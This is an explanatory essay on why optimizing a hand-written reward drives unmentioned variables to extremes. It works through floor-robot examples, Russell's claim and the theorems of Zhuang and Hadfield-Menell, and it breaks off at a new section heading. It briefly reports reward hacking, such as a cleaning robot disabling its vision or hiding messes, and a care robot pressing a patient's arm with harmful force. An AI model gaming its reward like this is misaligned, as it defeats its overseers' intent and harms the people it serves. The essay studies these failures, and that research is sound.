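# Why optimizing a reward over some variables drives unmentioned variables to extremes

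## The claim and the terms it uses

A reward function is a formula that scores what an AI system does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, designers often write this formula by hand, and the system then learns by trial and error, looking for the highest-scoring behaviour it can find. The formula covers only what its designer put into it. A robot that earns points only for clean floor gets the same score whether a vase is intact or broken.

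The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have argued that such gaps become more dangerous as the search gets better. They say a strong optimizer tends to push the unscored parts of the world to extreme values, because doing so usually raises the score, though perhaps only very slightly.

### Agents, policies, features and rewards

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot arm or a chess program. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The resulting sequence of states is a trajectory. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a mapping from the current time step and state to a probability distribution over actions. The optimal policy is the one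 with the highest expected total reward.

A feature is a measurable quantity of a state or trajectory. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. Their features include the distance from the gripper to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays. The reward for a state multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

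R = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θₙfₙ

The f's are the feature values and the θ's are the weights. A positive weight means that more of the feature is better, a negative weight means that less is better, and a weight of zero means that the feature makes no difference. A trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards for its states. Rewards can take other forms, but Abbeel and Ng used this one in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) for tasks such as driving, where people find it hard to write down exactly how they trade off one goal against another. Merker and colleagues still assume it.

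The argument depends on the difference between two rewards. The designed reward, which many papers call the proxy reward, is the function the designer wrote down. The intended reward, or true reward, is the function that would score outcomes as the designer values them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. Alice expects grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for those terrains and tests the robot on them. Those settings are her design environments. When the robot is deployed, it meets lava. Her designed reward lacks the heavy penalty on lava that her intended reward has, so the robot drives into the lava.

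Lava is an unmentioned quantity in this story, meaning that the designer may care about it but the reward she designed does not depend on it. A designer may leave a quantity out because she decided it had no value or because she never thought of it. The reward formula is the same in both cases, and so is the policy that maximizes it.

Agents also differ in how hard they search, so two agents with the same reward can behave very differently. Optimization strength is how close the search gets to the highest attainable designed reward, and real agents stop somewhere short of it. Nate Soares, then executive director of the AI alignment research institute MIRI, illustrated this in a talk at Google with the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which fills a cauldron for Mickey Mouse. The broom's program searches the available actions for as long as it has time and picks one with a relatively high expected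 score. Soares called this "sorta-argmax", after argmax, the mathematical term for the input that makes a function largest.

### Russell's statement

In November 2014, Edge.org published *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a conversation in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called talk of machines taking over a kind of mythology. He argued that if cheap drones start killing people, the problem is the drones, and it hardly matters whether teenagers or an algorithm direct them. Russell was one of those who replied.

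*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) describes a system that optimizes a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them and k is smaller than n. Russell wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which someone gets what he asked for instead of what he wanted. In the longer passage that Soares reproduced in the MIRI talk, Russell sets machine consciousness aside and focuses on the ability to make high-quality decisions in the service of a function that a human wrote. His argument therefore requires a competent machine and an incomplete function, but not a malicious machine.

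Suppose that a robot's behaviour fixes its speed, route, noise and water use, and that the objective depends only on speed and route. Then n is 4, k is 2, and noise and water use are the remaining variables. The objective alone neither fixes nor moves them. If noise has no connection with speed or route, every noise level scores the same, so optimization doesn't push noise in either direction. Optimization moves an unmentioned quantity only through a coupling, a link in the world through which changing that quantity raises or lowers the designed reward. For example, if faster motors are louder, noise goes up with speed. Russell doesn't mention the coupling in his sentence. Presumably the word "often" stands in for it, on the assumption that in a rich environment most things have some connection with most others.

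Russell has since put the point in other ways. In the slides for his lecture *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he writes that if the designer omits elements of human values, an optimal policy will often set them to extreme values. This version is narrower because it covers only things that people value and assumes an agent that optimizes perfectly.

Russell later made a similar argument, but it reasons from harm back to omission. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had said that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society to achieve human goals without understanding the problems it was causing for those same humans. Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that if the best plan for reaching the goals causes problems for people, then the goals must have left out something those people value. The machine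 may well know about the problems, but they don't count in its objective. This argument is close to true by definition, although the harm could also arise if the goals included the damaged thing but gave it too little weight. The 2014 statement predicts that an omission will usually lead to harm, and the later argument gives no reason to think so.

### Side effects and exploits

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the engineering version of the claim. It sorted accidents by where in the design process they arise, and traced both negative side effects and reward hacking to a wrong objective, one that leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

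A negative side effect arises when the designer writes an objective for one task and ignores the rest of a large environment. Amodei and colleagues write that the designer then "implicitly expresses indifference" over variables that it might be harmful to change. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If it earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. They warn of major disruption for the sake of "even a tiny advantage" on the task. Because vases have a weight of zero in the weighted sum, a route that breaks the vase but saves half a second beats a route that spares it, and it would still win if there were a hundred vases in the way.

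The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but there may be many kinds of "vase", including electrical sockets the robot could short out and walls it could damage, and listing them all may not be feasible. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, compare this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI in which a formal description of an action has to specify what stays the same as well as what changes. A reward likewise has to cover what not to do, which is a much longer list than what to do. An impact penalty is meant to make that list unnecessary. It is a term added to the reward that penalizes the agent for changing its surroundings, whatever the task.

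A side effect, in the neutral sense, is any change an agent makes to something outside its task while pursuing the task. Some side effects are welcome, and Amodei and colleagues note that there is no need to avoid one that everybody likes. They still expect side effects to be bad on average, because the world may already reflect what people want, and a disturbance is more likely to make it worse than better. Shah and colleagues built a small counterexample in which a person wants a toy train to keep running, but the train stops unless a robot brings it a fresh battery. Both impact penalties in their comparison penalized the robot for using up a battery, and when the task reward covered only reaching a door, the robot let the train stop under either penalty.

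Reward hacking, or an exploit, is a way of scoring highly on the designed reward that defeats its purpose. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes. It might switch off its vision so that it finds none, cover the messes with something opaque, or hide from people who would point out new ones. The robot that breaks a vase while moving the box has still done its task, whereas the robot with its vision off has cleaned nothing. Both failures can have the same cause, though, because a reward that depends only on messes in view leaves messes out of view as an unmentioned quantity. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimizes it.

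### Two claims inside the argument

The step from omission to harm combines a claim about designers with a claim about optimizers, and the two call for different evidence.

According to the omission claim, a designer who leaves a quantity out of a reward gives only weak evidence of being indifferent to it if the quantity never varied in the design environments. Alice's reward had no lava penalty, but her test ground had no lava, so a reward with the penalty would have led to the same behaviour there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot should treat the two rewards as equally likely to be what Alice meant, regardless of which one she wrote. If half her test ground had been lava, the missing penalty would have been much stronger evidence that she was indifferent to lava.

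Merker and colleagues draw a related distinction for rewards that a robot learns from human demonstrations. They separate features that the person taught well from those that are underspecified and those that are irrelevant to the task. For an irrelevant feature, such as the distance to an apple on the table, their method starts with a prior concentrated near zero weight. For an underspecified one, such as the distance to a person, it starts with a flat prior that favours no weight over any other. Features become underspecified in their setting because people cannot attend to everything while they teach, not because a quantity stayed constant. The paper therefore does not test the omission claim directly, but it does show how to distinguish a feature that does not matter from one whose importance has not yet been specified. A hand-written reward omits the term in both cases.

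The extremes claim is that strongly optimizing the designed reward drives unmentioned variables to extreme values. This claim is about optimizers and doesn't depend on what anyone wanted, so a researcher can check it with a formula or a simulator.

Either claim can be true when the other is false. A designer may leave out the order in which a robot visits the rooms because she does not care about it, so a bizarre order does her no harm. She may also care a great deal about the paintings on the wall and forget to mention them, yet the paintings stay safe because the robot gains no reward by touching them. Harm occurs when she fails to mention a quantity she cares about and the optimizer pushes it in a direction she dislikes.

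### A floor-cleaning robot

For example, a designer gives a floor-cleaning robot one point for each square metre it cleans. In an hour, the robot cleans 100 + 20w square metres, where w is its water flow.

In the building where the designer worked, the pump had a single setting, w = 2. The robot cleaned 140 square metres an hour there, and no reward the designer could have written would have changed the flow. Water also damages the floor. Measured in the same points, the damage costs the owner 5w² an hour, which comes to 20 at the pump's only setting. The designed reward omits it. Per hour, then:

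- designed reward: 100 + 20w
- intended reward: 100 + 20w − 5w²

With the pump fixed, the two formulas differ by 20 points an hour whatever the robot does, so the difference could not have affected its choices. Then the owner buys a new machine on which the robot sets w anywhere from 0 to 10.

Floor damage is the unmentioned quantity here, and the building with the fixed pump is the design environment. The designer wrote a reward for area, with no reward for water, so the 20w term comes from how mops work on floors. This term also couples the reward to floor damage, since each extra unit of flow adds 20 points an hour and causes more damage.

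### What counts as extreme

"Extreme" can mean at the edge of the feasible range. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell use it in this sense in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), where they prove, under stated conditions, that optimization drives unmentioned attributes to their minimum. On the new cleaning machine, the edges are w = 0 and w = 10. The word can also mean outside past experience. A flow of 5 is in the middle of the machine's range, but it is two and a half times the highest flow ever reached in the design building. This second sense is weaker, because an agent that stops well short of every limit may still push a quantity to a value nobody has tested.

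An extreme value, in either sense, is not bad by definition. A flow of 0 is at the edge of the feasible range, just as a flow of 10 is, but it does the floor no harm. Most owners would like the dust on their floors to be at its lowest feasible value. A flow of 2.1 is outside all past experience, but by the intended reward it makes the owner only a twentieth of a point an hour worse off.

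## Why designers leave out what never varied

The designer of the floor-cleaning robot could test her reward for a year in the building with the fixed pump and never find out that it lacked a term for water damage, because adding the term would not change the robot's behavior there. This follows from algebra alone, but how often designers leave such terms out, and what to conclude when they do, also depends on people.

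### A constant term cancels

Write Fᵢ(π) for the expected total of feature i over a trajectory when the robot follows policy π. The policy's score is then

J(π) = θ₁F₁(π) + θ₂F₂(π) + … + θₙFₙ(π)

Suppose that the last feature has the same total, c, on every trajectory that is possible in the design environments. Then Fₙ(π) = c for every policy, and the difference between any two policies π and π′ is

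J(π) − J(π′) = θ₁[F₁(π) − F₁(π′)] + … + θₙ[c − c]

The last bracket is zero, so θₙ disappears. The policies rank the same whatever its value, so the robot learns the same behaviour.

In the floor example, a tidy route cleans 140 square metres in an hour and a clumsy one cleans 90. Their scores under the designed reward are 140 and 90. The intended reward subtracts 20 from each for water damage, giving 120 and 70. If water did ten times as much harm, the scores would be −60 and −110. The tidy route wins by 50 points in all three cases.

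The total over the trajectory has to be constant, not just the value at each moment. Here the total is constant, and so cancels, because every run lasts an hour. If the robot could return to its dock early, it would do less damage on a shorter run. With damage at 200 points an hour and cleaning worth only 140, its best policy under the intended reward would be to dock at once, and the designer would see a difference between the two rewards.

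A quantity that varies only a little is nearly as hard to detect. Suppose the pump wears and its flow drifts between 1.9 and 2.1. Hourly damage then ranges from about 18 to 22 points, which is easy to miss when routes differ by 50 points.

The same algebra explains some exploits. If two features always move together in the design environments, their difference is constant, so no test there can show which one the reward should depend on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a case in which two sensors agreed about the terrain during design and disagreed later. The designed reward relied on only one of them, and the robot went to cells where one sensor's readings matched the target and the other's matched grass. The cleaning robot that switches off its vision is another example. As long as its camera stays on, the number of messes in view equals the number in the room, and a designer can reward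 either one without noticing the difference.

### Why more of the same testing does not help

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate two reasons why behaviour may fail to reveal the reward. The first is harmless. In their setting, where tasks run forever and later rewards count for less, adding the same constant to every state's reward or changing the reward's units never changes the best policy in any environment. The second, which they call experimental unidentifiability, is that two rewards differ by more than this, but the environments tried so far don't distinguish them.

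In the old building, the damage term looks like a harmless constant. It varies on a machine with an adjustable pump, so the problem was experimental, meaning that only a different environment could have exposed it. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose how actions change the state needs only a small number of environments to learn as much about the reward as behaviour can ever reveal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments are typically enough to fix the reward up to a constant if the agent's choices include some randomness. The two environments have to differ in the right way, though, and a second building with the same fixed pump would add no information about water.

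Ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in that use (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). The floor designer's reward meets this condition as long as the robot stays in buildings with the old pump, but not on the new machine, where the best flow depends on the weight that her tests could not reveal.

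Designers tend to find a reward by testing versions of it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) draws on correspondence with researchers who had published work on self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had written a linear reward, then tuned its weights or revised its features by trial and error until the learned policy satisfied them. A designer working this way adds a term when she sees something go wrong. A quantity that can't change during testing can't go wrong then, so nothing prompts her to add a term for it.

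Automating reward design doesn't obviously fix this. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code based on the result. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients, which cannot add a feature missing from the code.

Changing the test environments looks more promising. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that chooses the designer's next environment to expose faults in the current reward. Starting from six random initial environments, it did better than picking further environments at random or because they looked difficult. Some of the useful environments had looked easy. The researchers fixed a true reward in advance, so the experiment tested what the environments can reveal, and a human designer might still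 miss the faults.

### How much silence reveals

Now suppose that somebody reads a designed reward, finds no term for some quantity, and wants to know whether the designer cares about it. Before reading, the reader thinks the chance is 0.5. A designer who cares about a quantity and considers it while writing will mention it with probability 0.95. She never mentions a quantity that she doesn't care about or didn't consider. Let q be the chance that a designer who cares about the quantity considered it. Then

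P(silent | cares) = 1 − 0.95q

P(silent | does not care) = 1

and by Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new evidence,

P(cares | silent) = (1 − 0.95q) / (2 − 0.95q)

If the quantity never varied, q might be 0.1. The chance that the designer cares is then 0.905/1.905, or about 0.475, so her silence has barely lowered it from 0.5. If she kept seeing the quantity change, q might be 0.9, and the chance falls to 0.145/1.145, or about 0.13. Leaving a quantity out of the formula is therefore fairly strong evidence that she doesn't care about it if she often saw it change, but nearly worthless as evidence if it never varied.

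These inputs are invented, but some data exist on how often people fail to mention what they care about. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students who were choosing a summer internship to list every objective that mattered to them. The students had a week to think and got a reminder partway through. They then saw a master list of 29 objectives and ticked those relevant to them. On average they ticked 14.8, of which they had listed only 6.8. A typical student had therefore left out about 22 of the 29 objectives, and about 8 of those 22, or 36 percent, mattered to the student. The same calculation for two earlier studies, on choosing a business school, gives 35 and 32 percent.

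The formula gives 34 percent for q = 0.5, so these students behaved roughly as if they had considered half of what they cared about. They rated the objectives they had forgotten almost as important as the ones they had listed (6.8 against 7.4 out of 9). In one of the school studies, 35 percent of participants did not list the objective they later ranked first.

I would not rely on the exact percentages, because the researchers filled the master list with plausible objectives, and people may tick an objective without caring much about it. Choosing an internship is also very different from designing a reward function. More importantly, schools and internships differ in most of the ways on the list, so these people forgot things that did vary. The studies therefore support the general point that failing to mention something is weak evidence of not caring about it, but they don't show that this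 evidence is even weaker when the thing never varies. In a follow-up, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people consider too narrow a range of objectives and don't think deeply enough within that range. An environment in which nothing about water ever changes presumably narrows the range further, because it gives the designer no reason to think about water.

The model also makes silence look more informative than it is, because it assumes that a designer who cares about a constant quantity, and has thought of it, will nearly always write it down. She has little reason to, since the term would have no effect on the robot she is building. If she considers the quantity with probability 0.9 but then mentions it with probability 0.2, the chance that she cares about it, given her silence, is 0.45, close to the figure for a quantity she probably never thought of.

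Professional guidance even recommends this kind of omission. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in 2024, tells analysts to weight a criterion by how much the options differ on it and how much that difference matters. Its example is buying a family car. Safety is highly important, but if all the cars under review score about the same on safety, analysts should give it a much lower weight than the other factors. This is sound advice for choosing among those cars. But someone who reused the weights to compare a group that included a car without brakes could end up choosing it, and couldn't tell from the weights alone that the original buyers cared about safety.

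### Grice and the frame problem

People often draw conclusions from what others leave out. In the best-known account of how they do this, by the philosopher Paul Grice, listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes saying as much as the conversation requires and no more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a standard example: someone who says that some of the apples are red usually implies that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Their method, inverse reward design, applies the same kind of inference to reward functions.

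When a test ground has no lava, the designer's silence about lava doesn't imply that she doesn't mind it. The inference in the apple example works because the speaker had the alternative in mind and mentioning it would have served a purpose. Neither condition holds for the designer.

People can also be expected to omit things they care about, for a Gricean reason. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that speakers leave out whatever they take the context to supply. Someone who asks a friend to mop the kitchen doesn't need to add "and leave the floorboards intact", because the friend will infer it. The same omission isn't safe with a robot that maximizes the designed reward as written, since it won't infer anything the reward leaves out.

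Xu and colleagues measured how much worse language models plan when an instruction leaves out a user's preference. They gave models vague household instructions and records of what the same user had done before, then counted the edits needed to turn each model's plan into the correct one. On tasks where the unstated preference concerned such things as where to store food, GPT-5.5 was off by about 6 edits when it planned directly from text records of past behaviour. When the researchers told it the preference, the error fell to 0.14 edits. The model could therefore carry out the preference, and its errors came mostly from not knowing what the user had left out. These preferences differ from user to user, so they are harder to guess than one that most people share, such as wanting the floorboards intact.

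Writing down everything that context normally supplies would be a huge job, as the frame problem illustrates. A program that reasons in formal logic can't conclude that painting a box leaves it in the same place unless it has a statement from which that follows. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N such statements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. With 50 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 50,000. The natural remedy is a default, the "common sense law of inertia", under which an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

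A reward designer has a shorter list to write, because she can weight each property of the outcome instead of each pair of action and property. In the example, she would need 1,000 weights. She still has to think of all 1,000 properties, and her assumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them makes this harder. When she pictures the robot mopping, the walls, wiring and floorboards stay the same, so it doesn't occur to her to ask the robot to leave them unchanged.

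A weighted sum gives a weight of zero to any variable the designer didn't mention, so the robot is free to change it. An impact penalty gives the robot some reason to leave such variables as they are. Better reasoning about the world would not, because a robot that foresees it will break a vase still has no reason to go around it if the reward doesn't include vases.

### Four causes of silence

Constancy is only one reason why a quantity might be missing from a reward. For the floor robot, at least four are possible:

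| Why the designer left it out | Example | Could tests in the design building reveal the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| It never varied | Water damage with a fixed pump | No |
| It varied, but the robot could not affect it | Fading from sunlight | No, if its cost simply adds to the rest |
| She knew it mattered but could not measure it well | Slow rot under the boards | Yes, if someone lifts the boards |
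| She judged it unimportant | The order of the rooms | If she is right, there is no gap |

The constancy argument fits the first two rows. Sunlight fades a floor more in June than in December, but on any given day the fading is the same under every policy. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) prove a general version in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. They split the state into a part the agent can influence and a part that evolves on its own, such as customer demand in a mobile phone network. If the reward is the sum of one term that depends only on the outside part and another term for everything else, then any policy that is optimal for the second term alone is optimal for the whole reward, so a designer can drop the first term. They drop it because its noise slows learning.

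The result holds only if the parts are added together. If water does more harm to boards that the sun has dried out, then sunlight changes the best flow, and the designer can't ignore it even though the robot has no control over the sun. The result also requires that the robot can't affect the outside part. If the robot controls the blinds, it can cause fading.

A designer may deliberately leave a variable out of the reward because it never varied, even if she cares about it a lot. This causes problems when someone reuses her reward for a robot with more abilities and has only the formula to go by.

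Poor measurement is a different problem from constancy, because the quantity varies, the robot affects it, and a good enough inspection would catch the fault. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example. A simulated care robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object. The reference reward evidently gave little or no weight to pressing that hard. Contact force is also hard to see on video. When two of the researchers rated clips for whether the robot had completed its task, their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on a set of robot-arm tasks such as pressing buttons, but at only 0.36 on the care tasks. Two raters make this a small study, but the force itself is not in doubt. It changed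 from moment to moment, and a simulator can report it exactly.

When a designer leaves a quantity out of the reward because she has considered it and judged it unimportant, the usual assumption that she is indifferent to it is correct. A robot that hesitated over the order of the rooms, for example, would only waste her time.

The students Bond and colleagues studied don't fit any of the four rows. Their objectives varied, were at least partly within their control, and were easy to put into words, but the students didn't think of them. I suspect that forgetting also accounts for a fair share of the gaps in real rewards. If so, constancy makes omission more likely but isn't necessary for it. A simple, direct test would be to give one group of designers an environment in which some quantity varies, give another group the same environment with that quantity held fixed, and count how many in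 each group write a term for it.

### When constancy shows that someone cares

When a variable has never varied, a designer's silence about it is weaker evidence that it doesn't matter. The constancy can also be evidence that the variable does matter to somebody. An office stays at 21 degrees all year because somebody pays for heating and cooling, and floors stay dry because people fix leaks. Many such quantities would drift if left alone, so if one has held steady for years, there is a good chance that somebody has been keeping it steady.

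Shah and colleagues point out that people easily forget to state preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. Because the surroundings reflect these preferences, their method can infer them from the state in which a robot finds the world. If Alice has been walking around a room for a long time and the vase in the middle is still whole, she has probably been taking care not to break it.

Bayes' rule can combine the two kinds of evidence. This example keeps the even prior and q = 0.1, and assumes that a quantity stays constant with probability 0.9 if people care about it and 0.3 if they don't. Given that the quantity was constant and the designer didn't mention it, the odds that she cares about it are (0.9 × 0.905) to (0.3 × 1), or about 2.7 to 1. This raises the probability that she cares from 0.5 to 0.73. When people work to keep a quantity steady, the designer may care strongly about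 it even if the reward omits it, and its steadiness makes that likely.

We can infer that people care about keeping a quantity constant only if they had the chance to disturb it and either held back or restored it. Gravity, for example, is constant without anyone maintaining it. Shah and colleagues include a room in which the vase stands far from any route Alice would sensibly take. It would stay intact there whether or not she cared about it, so their method gives its safety a weight near zero and the robot walks through the vase.

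The fixed pump could be either kind of case. Under the intended reward, a flow of 2 is the best setting. Raising it to 3 would add 20 points of cleaning but 25 of damage, and lowering it to 1 would lose 20 points of cleaning and save only 15 of damage. The manufacturer may have chosen 2 because it knew how water damages floors, or it may have used a one-speed pump because those were cheap and hit the best setting by luck.

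## How maximization pushes an unmentioned quantity to its limit

On the owner's new machine, a floor-cleaning robot that maximizes the designed reward, 100 + 20w, turns its water flow w up to the limit of 10. The intended reward also subtracts 5w² for damage to the floor:

| Flow | Designed reward | Water damage | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 140 | 20 | 120 |
| 4 | 180 | 80 | 100 |
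| 7 | 240 | 245 | −5 |
| 10 | 300 | 500 | −200 |

Raising the flow from 2 to 10 increases the designed reward from 140 to 300 but lowers the intended reward from 120 to −200. At a flow of 7, the owner would already do slightly better by leaving the robot off.

This result occurs because the area cleaned depends on the water flow and nothing in the designed reward falls as the flow rises. When the reward includes the damage term, the best flow is 2.

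A counterweight also has to be the right size and shape. Suppose the designer charges p points per unit of flow to save water, so the reward becomes 100 + (20 − p)w. The robot still sets the flow to 10 if the charge is below 20, and it sets the flow to 0 and mops dry if the charge is above 20. At exactly 20, every flow scores the same. No constant charge per unit makes a flow of 2 the single best setting, because the reward is a straight line in w, and a straight line can't have a single highest point between its ends.

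### Why linear problems end at corners

The same thing happens with more than one setting. In a linear program, the score is a weighted sum of the variables, and each constraint limits another weighted sum. Suppose the robot also has a brush whose pressure b adds 30 points per unit, and the brush and pump share a motor that limits w + b to 10. The designed reward is now 100 + 20w + 30b. The allowed settings form a triangle whose corners are no water and no brush (100 points), all water (300) and all brush (400). The robot chooses all brush, so the water flow drops to zero.

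A corner of the triangle always has the highest score because settings with equal scores lie on a straight line. The settings that score 250 lie on a line parallel to those that score 200. As the score increases, the line moves across the triangle, and it last touches the triangle either at a corner or along a whole edge. The textbook chapter *LP Formulation and Geometry* proves that, for any number of variables, if the allowed region has a corner and the problem has a best solution, then at least one corner is a best solution.

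Along any straight line, a linear score either stays constant or keeps rising in one direction. From any point inside the region, the robot can therefore move in some direction without lowering its score until it reaches a constraint. It can then move along that constraint in the same way until it meets another. With n variables, it takes n independent constraints to fix its position.

One exception is when the constraints contradict each other, so no setting is allowed. Another is when the score can rise without end, as it would with a pump of unlimited flow, so no setting is best. Settings can also tie. If water and brush each added 20 points, every way of splitting the 10 units would score 300, and the robot could stop at any of them. If an unmentioned quantity has no coupling to the reward, all its values tie in the same way.

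A corner of the allowed region also doesn't have to put every variable at an extreme. If the brush can go no higher than 6, the best corner is b = 6 and w = 4, which scores 360. There the robot runs the brush at its limit and uses all of the motor's capacity, but the water flow is near the middle of its range.

If the score or the constraints are nonlinear, the best point may lie between the corners, as the flow of 2 does under the intended reward. Few real tasks are linear throughout, so to show that optimization generally pushes variables towards extremes, we need an argument that also holds for nonlinear tasks.

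### A world with one shared budget

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell give such an argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes, which are the things the designer cares about. A state s is a list of L numbers, and sᵢ is the value of attribute i. The model has four parts:

- The intended reward U depends on all L attributes. It is continuous, and it rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
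- The designed reward V depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. It is continuous and rises with each of those J.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and rises with every attribute. C works like a shared budget, because more of anything uses up more of it.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

The robot starts from a feasible state and changes the world continuously, passing only through feasible states, while the designed reward approaches the highest value it can reach. The model includes no other assumptions about the robot's algorithm or path.

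More of an attribute is always better in this model, so it must represent floor damage by its opposite, the floor's condition. Let a = 20w be the extra area that water lets the robot clean, and let h = −5w² be the floor's condition. Since w = a/20, the floor's condition is at best −a²/80, so the constraint is h + a²/80 ≤ 0. The designed reward is 100 + a, and the intended reward is 100 + a + h. The lower bound on h is −500, its value at full flow.

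In the floor example, the coupling came from how mops work, but here it is assumed to hold between all attributes. They draw on the same budget, so cutting any one of them makes room for more of any other.

### Any slack can be traded for reward

According to Theorem 1 of the paper, if a robot settles into a final state while maximizing the designed reward, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

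The idea of the proof is that the robot can't have reached its maximum score while the floor is in better condition than the worst possible. It could still let the floor get slightly worse and use the freed budget to clean more, which would raise its score.

In symbols, call the final state ŝ and suppose that ŝₖ > bₖ for some unmentioned attribute k.

1. Lower attribute k by a small amount ε, keeping it at or above bₖ. Because C rises with every attribute, C is now strictly below zero.
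2. Because C is continuous, some mentioned attribute j can rise by a small amount δ > 0 without taking C above zero. The resulting state s′ is therefore feasible.
3. V does not depend on attribute k and rises with attribute j, so V(s′) > V(ŝ).
4. The designed reward was approaching its highest attainable value, and V is continuous, so V(ŝ) should have been that value. This is a contradiction, so ŝₖ = bₖ.

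Step 1 relies on the coupling between the attributes, and step 3 relies on V not depending on the unmentioned one. The proof does not assume linearity. It also puts no limit on the ratio between ε and δ, so a robot that maximizes V would give up a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one.

The intended reward doesn't appear in the four steps. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem holds even if true utility does not rise with every attribute. The robot would also run down an attribute that nobody cared about, as long as keeping that attribute up used some of the budget. The theorem is more specific than Russell's "extreme values", because it shows that unmentioned attributes go down. Keeping them up uses resources that the robot could turn into reward.

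The theorem covers only a robot that settles. If the designed reward has no ceiling, the state may go on changing forever.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that it ["may not even be suboptimal"](#). Neth gives an example in which it is optimal. Two features x and y share a budget, x + y ≤ 5, and neither can go below zero. True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy, or designed reward, is y alone. The robot drives y to 5 and the unmentioned feature, x, to its lower bound of zero. This gives a true utility of 10, the highest the budget allows.

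### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which omission is certain to be costly. For every utility level u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and give the designer at least u must form a compact set, meaning one that includes its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. This condition does not involve the lower bounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain it loosely as meaning that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable.

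The condition fails in Neth's example, where trading a unit of x for a unit of y adds a point of utility however often the robot does it. In the floor example, the trade gets steadily worse. One more square metre is always worth 1 point, but it adds 1 point of damage at a flow of 2 and 5 points at a flow of 10.

According to the theorem, the condition holds exactly when, for every designed reward, every attribute k that it leaves out, and every utility level u, however low, maximizing the reward brings utility down to u or lower if the lower bound of k is low enough. For the floor robot with u = −1,000, a pump that could reach a flow of 17 would be enough, because the damage would be 1,445 points and the intended reward −1,005.

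The proof that compactness leads to this outcome extends the argument for Theorem 1. The feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, so one of them has the highest designed reward in the set. If the lower bound on attribute k is low enough, a little of k in that state can be traded for a little of a mentioned attribute. The resulting state is feasible and has a higher designed reward than any state in the set. Because the robot approaches the highest possible designed reward, it has to leave the set, and utility falls below u. For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that compactness fails and construct a designed reward that a robot can maximize while utility keeps returning to u or above.

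Few designers could check compactness directly, so Proposition 1 gives a simpler condition that guarantees it. Define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of attribute i is roughly how much utility the designer gets by spending one more unit of budget on it. Compactness follows if three conditions hold. First, each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero. Economists call this diminishing returns, where either people value each extra unit less or each extra unit costs more. Second, U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Third, the budget cost of each attribute always rises at no less than some fixed positive rate.

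Diminishing returns are so common that the theorem seems widely applicable. They also explain why only the later exchanges hurt the designer. The early ones take from plentiful attributes and add to scarce ones, so they may help.

### A recommender with four attributes

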